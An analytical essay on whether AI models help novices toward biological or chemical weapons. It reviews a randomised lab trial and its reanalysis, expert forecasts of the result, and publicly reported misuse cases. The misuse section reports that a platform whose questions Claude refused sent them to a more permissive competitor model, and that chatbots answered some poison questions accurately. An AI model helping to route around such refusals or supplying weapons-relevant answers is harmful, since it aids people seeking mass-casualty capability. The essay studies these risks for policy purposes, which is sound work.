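Growing cells requires clean technique and the ability to tell whether cells are healthy. The researchers in the Active Site trial thought it would be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the group without AI succeeded, far more than they had expected. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, so video may convey some of the skill that written instructions cannot. These results weaken the claim that novices need a teacher at their side, but they also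 suggest that a chatbot's text is a poor way to teach manual work.

Assembling DNA was hard for novices in a different way, because much of the difficulty comes before the lab work. Participants had to compare genetic sequences and choose the right pieces and method. The models often gave wrong answers, although a language model might be expected to do well at this. The AI group did slightly worse than the internet group.

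*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) reports a closer look at this task by SecureBio and RAND. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 used an approach in their last attempt that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, and since only 12 of them went on to succeed, most seemed to have failed at the manual work. But many had requested several options, only some of which were right, and their notebooks show that they often used the wrong ones.

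Twelve successes are 21% of 56 people but 41% of 29. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore argue that the manual step may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed, and that bad advice from the models partly caused the low success rate. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether the other 31 people would have succeeded with the right approach.

The 41% does not show how often good advice would have led to success, because the 29 were not a random sample of the 60. They may have been more careful or more capable than the rest, which would also have helped them with the manual work. In the trial, 16% of the 77 people in the AI group completed the task. If the other 31 had received the right advice and also succeeded 41% of the time, the total would have been about 25 people, or 32%. If only one in ten of them had succeeded, it would have been about 15, or 20%.

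The researchers classified each person by their last attempt, which also pushes the 41% upwards. Someone who had the right approach, failed because of clumsy work and then switched to a wrong approach would count as having chosen badly, while everyone who succeeded must have used a workable approach. Some failures of manual skill may therefore be counted as failures of advice.

The 41% also does not measure uplift, which would require the same count for the internet group. The internet group assembled the DNA slightly more often, so the models' advice on this task seems to have been no better overall than what novices could find or work out for themselves.

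Bad advice and lack of skill are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests, because a trained biologist would have noticed many of the models' mistakes. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its tests of Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that the people who most need a model's help are the least able to judge it.

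The distinction still matters for forecasting, because developers can improve a model's advice within months, while a novice's manual skill improves only with practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. If so, the 2025 trial probably understates how much current models would help with this task. Nobody knows by how much, because a novice may still fail at the work even when a model answers the old questions correctly.

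### Whether a trial understates or overstates the danger

An uplift trial measures how much help people get from a model, which may be less than the model could give. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a novice cannot describe. However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test this. Using AI more might therefore not have made much difference by itself.

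A co-author of the trial wrote for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that it was still unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect of AI. Participants may learn to use a new model too slowly, and outside developers may take months to build useful tools around it. A determined attacker could also work longer than 156 hours and study at home, which the trial's rules forbade.

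Other conditions made the participants' work easier than an attacker's. They had a ready-made laboratory, did not have to buy anything or hide what they were doing, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. These advantages raise the success rates of both groups, so they do not necessarily exaggerate the difference that AI makes. The trial cannot show whether AI would help an attacker more or less with buying equipment than with using it.

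The average over a group of novices may also be the wrong measure. Five people completed all three core tasks without AI. If AI mainly helped people like them attempt something harder, their success on these tasks would not show it. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that AI helped more than others, such as participants with more biology experience or better reasoning skills, and found none. But they could check this only on the cell-growing task, and a trial too small to detect a doubling for everyone has little chance of detecting a larger effect on a few.

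### Work that no trial has covered

No published trial has compared skilled people working in a laboratory with and without AI. Anthropic tested PhD biologists only on writing documents, and the participants in the two laboratory trials were novices. Skilled people may gain less from AI because they already know more, or they may gain more because they ask better questions and notice bad answers. They are much closer to being able to make a weapon, so even a small improvement for them could matter more than a large one for a novice. Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students. According to METR, trials of expert teams working on new designs would be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

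The published laboratory trials are also out of date. The newest model in the Active Site trial became available in August 2025, when participants had only a few sessions left. No published trial has tested novices in a laboratory with the models of late 2026. METR notes that four leading models came out while the trial was running. It proposes at least two large trials a year, each covering several models, to check whether quicker written tests are still reliable. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is not much for a large AI company. But it took four people more than a year of concentrated work.

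A trial that reports months after a model's release can still be useful if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can then tighten the safeguards. The developer cannot do this for copies that people have already downloaded, so a trial of a downloadable model would have to come before the release to prevent any harm.

There has been no comparable trial in chemistry. Anthropic asked two specialists in chemical weapons defence to probe Mythos Preview, and their impressions resembled those of the biologists. Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third rated it zero, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. A randomised trial could help explain such a disagreement, and Active Site names chemical synthesis as another possible use of its method.

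## How well experts predicted the laboratory trial

In August 2025, as its eight-week trial of novices was ending, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to find out what result experts expected. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Respondents predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks with AI and without it. They also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic, and most estimated it again after learning the result. Recording predictions in advance matters because people who hear a surprising result often feel that they expected it all along.

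### Predictions and outcome

The table shows the median predictions. The last column divides the figure with AI by the figure without it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. A prediction of 27% meant that about 21 of the 77 people with AI would finish, but only four did.

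Chance could explain the error about novices without AI, because five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time if the true success rate were 12%. It cannot explain the error about novices with AI, because at a true rate of 27%, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed in only about one in a million trials. Even at the 16% that superforecasters predicted, this would happen in only about 0.4% of trials.

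The researchers who ran the trial had made the same mistake when they planned its size. Hong and colleagues explain that the work proved much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. They also cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments, so part of the error may have nothing to do with AI or biology.

The virologists did worst at predicting how many people would succeed, but their medians imply the smallest proportional benefit from AI. The implied ratio is 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated from all five tasks combined. Dividing one median by another does not give the typical virologist's view of the ratio, so this match does not prove that virologists judged AI best. Still, their main mistake seems to have been about novices rather than about AI, perhaps because people who have done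 a procedure for years forget how often it went wrong at first.

### How the institute scored the forecasts

The institute ranked respondents by their scores on 12 questions with known answers. It used S-scores, a type of scoring rule for forecasts that consist of several points in a range, such as a median and a value that the forecaster thinks the result has a 90% chance of staying below. In a common version of such a rule, q is the stated value, t is the chance that the result falls below it, and x is the actual result. The penalty for each stated value is:

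- t × (x − q) if the result is above the stated value
- (1 − t) × (q − x) if it is below

Suppose one forecaster gives a median of 40% for the AI group and a 90% chance that the result will be below 70%. With a result of 5.2%, her penalties are 17.4 and 6.5, or 23.9 in total. Another gives 16% and 35%, and his penalties total 8.4. A very wide range would not have protected him, because the penalty grows as the 90% value rises above the result. If that value had been too low, the penalty for each point of error would have been nine times as large.

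The best-scoring fifth of respondents consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, the chance of having no virologists in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. However, the institute also tried other cut-offs and calls the choice of a fifth arbitrary.

### How far to trust the ranking

The institute found no statistically significant differences between the groups it compared. The closest to significant was the gap between the virologists' median forecast of success with AI (40%) and everyone else's (20%), with a p-value of 0.065. If the groups held the same views, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. The p-values for superforecasters compared with all the other experts were 0.239 for success with AI and 0.727 for success without it.

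These p-values come from t-tests, which compare means, although the institute reported medians beside them. For novices without AI, the superforecasters' median was 8% and the other experts' was 20%, so a p-value as high as 0.727 suggests that the means were much closer than the medians. A few superforecasters may have given very high answers.

The institute also checked the ranking by repeatedly resampling the people it had surveyed and recalculating each group's median. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest median, the biosecurity experts the next lowest and the virologists the highest. The order was therefore fairly stable, but surveying a different set of similar people might well have produced another one.

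Resampling cannot make up for having only one trial. Success was rarer than almost everyone expected, which gave an advantage to people who habitually give low estimates. The same habit made the superforecasters less accurate on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, where overall they were no more accurate than the experts. The trial is a reason to trust superforecasters a little more about how novices perform in laboratories, but it is only weak evidence that they deserve more trust on other questions.

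### What people did with the news

Respondents to the first survey estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200.

People who predicted the trial well held fairly similar views on this risk to the other participants. The median among the 15 best was 0.18%, and their answers also varied widely. Two-thirds of them were superforecasters, which may explain their slightly lower median better than their knowledge of novices does.

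Three months later, 65 of the 77 people answered again after learning the trial's result and seeing one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, six lowered their estimate, eight left it unchanged and one raised it, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

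Such small changes in a median can result from who is counted. The study's main text gives 0.3% as the first median for all 77 people, but a footnote gives 0.2% for all 77 and 0.3% only for the 65 who answered twice. If the footnote is right, leaving out 12 people changed the median as much as the trial did.

Respondents' estimates were also closer together in the second survey, but this is weak evidence that they were more accurate, because respondents had seen one another's answers. Conformity alone would probably not have lowered the median, since people with low estimates would have moved up as others moved down. Almost three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them, which suggests that the trial itself had some influence.

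### Whether the change was too small

The trial seems to have surprised experts more than the fall in the risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% would suggest. But the estimate covered attacks by novices as well as laboratory accidents and attacks by states or trained scientists, and the trial provided little evidence about the last three.

Suppose a forecaster estimated the risk at 0.3% and attributed 0.15 percentage points of that to novices with AI. Before the trial, she expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks. Afterwards, she expects about 9% to do so by 2028, a figure roughly halfway between the panel's new forecasts for 2026 and 2030. If the risk from novices is proportional to their success rate, that part of her estimate should fall by two-thirds, to 0.05 points, and her total to 0.2%, the same change as in the median forecast. A forecaster who had attributed only 0.03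 points to novices would end up at 0.28% and might leave her answer unchanged.

The trial's limits were another reason for caution. It could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, and it tested models from mid-2025, while the question was about 2028. A co-author wrote for METR that the result had led several people to lower their risk estimates "somewhat", but that it directly addressed only one way AI could increase the danger. Respondents lowered their estimates of novices' ability to build a virus much more than their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. They had apparently taken account of the result, but thought novices' skill was only one part of the danger.

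It is harder to explain why nine experts raised their estimates. Some may have adjusted towards colleagues' higher estimates, and others may have reacted to AI models released between the surveys. The institute's summary does not give their reasons.

### Reactions to results that do not exist yet

The institute also asked how respondents' estimates would change if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. These were the median answers:

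| Assumed success with AI | Risk of a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, compared with 5% without AI | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In these answers, each extra percentage point of success adds a little over 0.02 percentage points to the estimated risk. At that rate, learning that 5% of novices had succeeded with AI, instead of the expected 27%, should have lowered the estimate by more than 0.4 points, which is more than the entire original estimate of 0.3%. A panel that puts the risk at 0.7% if 25% of novices succeed should have started near 0.7% when it expected 27% to succeed.

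The imagined repeat involves a larger effect of AI, because it has 5% of novices succeeding without AI, whereas the median respondent before the trial expected 12%. The medians may also belong to different people. Even so, the mismatch is large enough to suggest that respondents reacted more strongly to the imagined bad result than to the good result of the actual trial. A government that plans to act if a new trial finds 25% success should therefore not assume that experts would then put the risk at 0.7%.

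Respondents did not expect such a result soon. After seeing the 2025 outcome, their median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat (five or six people in a group of 77) and 11% in a 2030 repeat (eight or nine people). The middle half of the 2026 predictions ranged only from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one participant.

The respondents may have agreed only because they all started from the number they had just read. Rodriguez and colleagues later found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, which is a reason to think that 7% is too low. If better advice doubled the share of people who could assemble DNA, and the same proportion of them completed the other tasks, about 10% would succeed at all three, whereas three-quarters of the respondents predicted 7.5% or less.

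A repeat of the trial at the same size could show that the forecast was too low, but it could hardly confirm the forecast. If the true success rate with AI were 7%, ten or more of 77 people would succeed only about 4% of the time, so a count that high would suggest an underestimate. A count of five or six would be consistent with the forecast, but also with AI making no difference.

Active Site committed to repeating the study, but no results from a repeat appear to have come out by November 2026. MATS's *Active Site*, a page recruiting research fellows, mentions a new study of novices in 2026 and says the fellows should have chat logs, notebooks and task results from the study to work with. One proposed project would use data from both studies to estimate how participants would have done with a different AI model, and test those estimates against results the analysts had not seen. If this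 worked, predictions about new models could rest more on records of what novices did and less on experts' impressions.

### Two errors in opposite directions

AI matched top virologists on a written test years earlier than forecasters had expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory far less than forecast. These results suggest that experts underestimated AI's knowledge and overestimated how much that knowledge would help a beginner. This inference combines surveys of two different groups, and each group's error concerns only one result.

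Having underestimated AI's test scores may have led experts to overestimate how well novices with AI would do in the trial. AI had already outscored virologists on their own specialities by the time the institute asked about the trial, and a forecaster who had been too sceptical about test scores could easily have concluded that novices with AI would do well too. According to METR, the trial suggests that the current risk is lower than most experts had thought from test results.

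Experts overestimated the danger in the trial and underestimated it in the test, so halving or doubling every estimate would have made one of the two sets of forecasts worse. Even within the trial, the errors went both ways, since novices found growing human cells much easier than the researchers had expected.

A forecaster can also reach a reasonable overall estimate while misjudging the individual steps, because opposite errors can partly cancel. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 thought there was a 20% chance that AI would match virologists that year. She expected AI to make novices five times as likely to succeed if it did, and to have no effect if it did not. On average, she therefore expected AI to make them 1.8 times as likely to succeed. The 20% was far too low and the fivefold effect almost certainly too high, yet 1.8 is within the range consistent with the trial's combined analysis.

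### Why the estimate was not 1.5%

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, the median expert estimated the epidemic risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. After AI had matched such a team, the institute asked its panel for the laboratory trial about the risk in 2028. The median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier study's estimate without that condition. The two figures come from different panels, and there are several possible explanations for the difference.

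The institute recruited the two panels separately, so they probably consisted of different people. The second had a larger share of superforecasters, but this probably matters little, because generalist forecasters in the 2025 study gave answers similar to the experts'. The panels also gave similar answers to a comparable question, so their views of the danger were probably not very different. The first gave a median of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the second gave 1.3% if half of the novices in a repeat of the trial completed the core tasks.

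The definition of the outcome also changed, but that doesn't explain the gap. The 2025 study counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, while the later survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This broader definition should have made the later estimate higher, but it was lower.

Safeguards may account for part of the gap, since Anthropic and OpenAI both added protections between the virology result and the later survey. But experts in the 2025 study expected most of the added risk to be removed by a set of precautions that also included rules governments had not imposed across the major economies. The existing safeguards should therefore have removed less of the risk.

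The most likely explanation is that people's answers to "what if" questions poorly predict what they will think when the event happens. In early 2025, an AI that could match virologists seemed years away, so the experts may have taken it as a sign of fast progress in general. When it arrived, it was one more test result, and little else seemed to have changed. The question may also have prompted higher answers, because people asked to consider an alarming event may feel that their estimates should change. The later panel's reaction to the trial fits this pattern, since its estimate changed much less than its answers about hypothetical results implied.

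This does not mean that 0.3% is right and 1.5% wrong. The experts' earlier reasoning may have been sound, and they may then have failed to apply it, perhaps because some had not heard about the virology result or did not connect it with the question. The institute could find out by asking the 2025 panel the original question again, after reminding a randomly chosen half of the virology result and their earlier answers. If only the reminded half gave estimates near 1.5%, forgetfulness would be the main explanation. If both halves stayed near 0.3%, it would be more useful to learn why they abandoned the higher figure than to collect another median.

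## Misuse seen in deployed systems

AI companies can see part of what people do with their models because conversations pass through the companies' servers. Threat reports, leaks and court cases have made some of this use public since 2025. People ask chatbots for help with poisons and pathogens, but there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of AI helping anyone carry out a chemical or biological attack.

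### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases from the eight months to August 2026 in which scientists used Claude for work that could support a biological weapon. Anthropic is the only source for these cases and withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Research | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Refused to help with a grant application, but later helped edit research documents |
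| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Gave mostly clerical help with planning and data, using weaker models |
| How relatives of smallpox resist immune defences | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| An atlas of venoms, meant for new medicines | Helped build the atlas and software to optimise the molecules |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports |

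The evidence of danger is mostly circumstantial. The work on the mosquito-borne virus was planned for a military institute, and the scientist redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in official reports. But all five projects could also have had medical uses, and Anthropic does not claim that anyone meant harm. It banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on where customers may be located, not for weapons work.

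News coverage made the cases sound more alarming. The headline of the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* suggests that Anthropic blocked the work, but Claude's biological filter hardly interfered with the two toxin projects. The article does explain that the company could not tell whether the purpose was legitimate. MIT Technology Review wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged users asking how to make dangerous pathogens. This fairly describes the bird flu case, but a reader could easily picture a terrorist instead of a scientist with a laboratory.

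The cases therefore provide little evidence about the untrained loner in Amodei's warning. They also differ from the main threat that security experts identified in the survey Bettelheim and Owens cite, which was that AI would help less skilled people and states.

Anthropic says its investigators rarely see open malice because skilled attackers know that companies are watching and present their work as medicine, and because some scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. This explanation is plausible, but it means that innocent-looking conversations cannot count against the warning, and only evidence from outside the chat, such as what a laboratory later made, could do so.

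Anthropic also had reasons to publish the report. The Florida radio station WDBO noted that it came out while the company was planning a share offering, and two days after one of its researchers resigned over safety. Anthropic uses the cases to argue for verifying its customers' identities, which would suit a company that says foreign rivals are copying its models. These incentives don't make the cases false, but nobody outside the company can check them.

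Biology was not prominent in earlier reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) led with extortion, job fraud and ransomware, while NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* described influence operations and scams that OpenAI had reported. Biology may be more prominent now because more people are attempting misuse, because better models attract more scientists, or because investigators have started to look for it.

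The 2026 report also describes six cases involving conventional weapons. In one, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. None of the biological cases came as close to a weapon. That fits the view of the practitioners Olvera interviewed, who think most attackers would choose something other than a virus. This is weak evidence because Anthropic picked cases that were notable and new, so the number of cases of each kind doesn't measure how common that kind is.

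### Hundreds of questions about poisons

The largest known group of cases became public through a Wall Street Journal investigation, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates to 25 July 2026. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies. Pearl (2026) recounts in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Specialists who reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter.

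OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian account of the investigation, says people also asked Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok similar questions. It was unclear whether they wanted weapons or were testing how the chatbots would answer. There is evidence that people asked and that ChatGPT sometimes answered accurately, but not that anyone used the answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* calls it an open question whether chatbots add to the danger or only make public information easier to find.

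"Hundreds" is also hard to turn into a rate. If it means 500 people on a service with 500 million users, that is one user per million. Pearl places the questions in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder spreads them over the year that followed. The yearly rate could be about four per million on Pearl's dating, or one per million on The Decoder's.

### Court cases

In *Gates v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in California in 2026, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that the complaint includes screenshots of her conversations and describes a handwritten note listing substances and doses. Prosecutors in North Carolina charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case for lack of evidence. OpenAI said it had banned her and given information to the police. No court has found that a poisoning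 took place. If the screenshots are genuine, ChatGPT answered questions about a poison, but they don't show whether she acted on the answers or could have found the same facts in a book.

An Ohio man pleaded guilty to threatening more than 30 public officials by post. The Washington Times (2026) reported that nearly 50 of his letters contained a white powder that he passed off as poison, sometimes as ricin. According to the US Department of Justice, investigators who searched his devices found that he had discussed his crimes and their legal consequences with ChatGPT. His use of AI is well established, but nothing suggests that it made him more dangerous.

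In October 2026 a federal grand jury charged another Ohio man with possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). Prosecutors can convict him of possession without showing how he learned about the toxin, so a case like this can end without anyone saying publicly whether a chatbot was involved. Even if one was, that would not prove uplift, since people had ricin long before ChatGPT. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists American cases from 2003 to 2013, including that of a man who had kept ricin in a coffee can for years.

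Court records sometimes reveal AI use. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that a criminal complaint cited a bomber's chat history, and that this was the second such case that year. Both cases involved explosives. Investigators already search chat histories, so if police found the devices of someone who had carried out a chemical or biological attack, they would probably discover any use of a chatbot to plan it.

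### After a refusal

A refusal reduces the danger only if the user cannot get equally good help elsewhere. Claude's refusals did not stop the mosquito-borne virus project or the bird flu project. In the first case, the platform serving the scientists responded to the refusals by sending sensitive questions to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the platform's operator in May 2026, but he was back within days. In the second case, the researcher stayed with Claude but had to use weaker models, which Anthropic thinks greatly limited the help he received.

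Nobody can count requests to a model that runs on the user's own computer. Anthropic found that a model trained on a leading model's answers can gain dangerous biological abilities even if few of those answers are about biology, and that it does not inherit the leading model's safeguards. Pearl guesses that an uncensored equivalent of the most worrying models of 2026 could be available to malicious people in about two years. If serious attackers move to such models, companies may report fewer attempts even though the real number stays the same or grows.

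### False alarm or successful precaution

If no attack happens, the warning may have been wrong or the precautions may have worked. Waiting would take even longer to distinguish these explanations than to distinguish the earlier forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% a year. Suppose the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.4% if the warning is right and the precautions work, and 0.3% if AI adds nothing. These figures are borrowed from two medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study. It would take about 2,300 years without an epidemic to raise the odds that AI adds nothing, relative to the other explanation, tenfold. More effective precautions would bring the two rates closer together, making the absence of an epidemic even weaker evidence for either explanation.

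The two explanations, however, predict different things before an attack. If precautions are preventing attacks, there should be people they stopped, including some who really intended to kill and some who got far enough to need a laboratory or an order of DNA. If the warning was wrong because few people want such weapons, investigators who look carefully should find almost nobody. Five kinds of data would help distinguish the two explanations.

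To report flagged attempts per million users, companies would have to count the same thing. They could, for example, count accounts that asked for help making or releasing an agent able to kill many people, if two trained reviewers separately judged that the request was not for study, fiction or testing. Human review is essential because an automatic filter can flag mostly harmless users. If 100 of a service's 100 million users want a weapon, a filter that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users will flag about 10,090 people, of whom fewer than 1% are dangerous. Anthropic once searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not say how many users it had searched, so this is not a rate.

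Police could report how many of the people referred to them by AI companies had obtained materials, and how many were students or pranksters. At present there are few referrals to follow up. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* reports 15 to 30 referrals a year for violence of every kind, and says that staff wanted more while the company's lawyers argued for privacy. The number of referrals therefore depends on company policy as well as on danger. No US federal law requires companies to report such users.

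Investigators could record which model a suspect used. If unmonitored, downloadable models accounted for 10% of all chatbot use but 40% of chemical and biological cases, their users would be six times as likely as users of monitored models to appear in such a case. This could mean that safeguards prevent attacks, or only that malicious people avoid monitored models. If safeguards prevent attacks, the total number of cases should also be lower than it would otherwise have been. Researchers could estimate this reduction by comparing periods before and after companies tightened their safeguards.

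Companies that sell synthetic DNA could publish how many orders they refused and how many of those customers could not show a legitimate purpose. These figures could include people who use downloadable models, whose chats are not monitored but who may still have to buy materials. Chemical suppliers' reports of suspicious purchases could provide similar evidence about chemical weapons.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that detects misuse, investigates it, decides who was responsible and publishes the results. Outside reviewers with access to company logs could classify a random sample of conversations without knowing which ones the company had flagged. Because the sample would include unflagged conversations, it would show how much misuse the company misses. The reviewers would need strict privacy rules and could not examine conversations the company had not stored.

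### How many attempts to expect

The yearly risk is roughly the number of serious attempts a year times the chance that each succeeds, so a forecast of the risk implies a number of attempts for a given chance of success. An attempt is serious if someone intends to start an epidemic and has taken a practical step, such as trying to obtain materials. The table compares a worried forecaster, who thinks that without safeguards lone attackers would have a 1% chance a year of causing an epidemic, with a sceptic, who puts the chance at 0.01%. A typical reviewer of GovAI's work gave these two figures as the limits of the plausible range for the present risk.

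| Chance that a serious attempt would succeed without safeguards | Attempts a year, worried forecaster | Attempts a year, sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

Safeguards that make attempts fail do not lower these numbers, though safeguards that discourage people from trying would.

If both forecasters accept the middle row, and companies and police discover a third of all serious attempts, the worried forecaster should expect about ten confirmed cases over three years. The sceptic should expect none, with about a 10% chance of one or more. The probability of finding no cases would be only about 1 in 20,000 if the worried forecaster is right, and the probability of finding two or more would be about 1 in 200 if the sceptic is right. Three years of good data could therefore do more to show which forecaster is right than centuries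 of waiting for an epidemic.

Either forecaster could avoid being proved wrong by switching to another row. After three years without a case, the worried one could say that attempts are rare but one in 100 would succeed, which would make finding none unsurprising. Both should therefore state in advance how likely they think an attempt is to succeed. Follow-up would also test these estimates by showing how far people got before they gave up or the police stopped them. Someone who thinks people will try but doubts that AI gives them uplift can accept any number of attempts, but should expect them to stall where those of untrained plotters always did.

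If a billion people use chatbots, ten serious attempts a year is one per 100 million users. The flagged questions to ChatGPT were at least a hundred times as common, so even the worried forecaster should expect no more than about one flagged user in 100 to be serious. Finding nobody dangerous among 100 flagged users would therefore prove little. A check of 1,000 would be a fair test, but only if the serious users had not already moved to unmonitored models.

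The record so far does not support either high or low estimates of the risk. There appear to be no confirmed serious attempts to start an epidemic with AI, but so few cases have had any public follow-up that the share of attempts discovered may be close to zero.

Poisonings and small chemical attacks need a different test, because they happened regularly before AI. As more people use chatbots, both those who worry about AI uplift and those who doubt it should expect more poisoners to have consulted one, just as more of them once began to use search engines. Only those who worry about uplift should also expect the total number of poisonings and chemical attacks to rise, or a larger share of them to kill.
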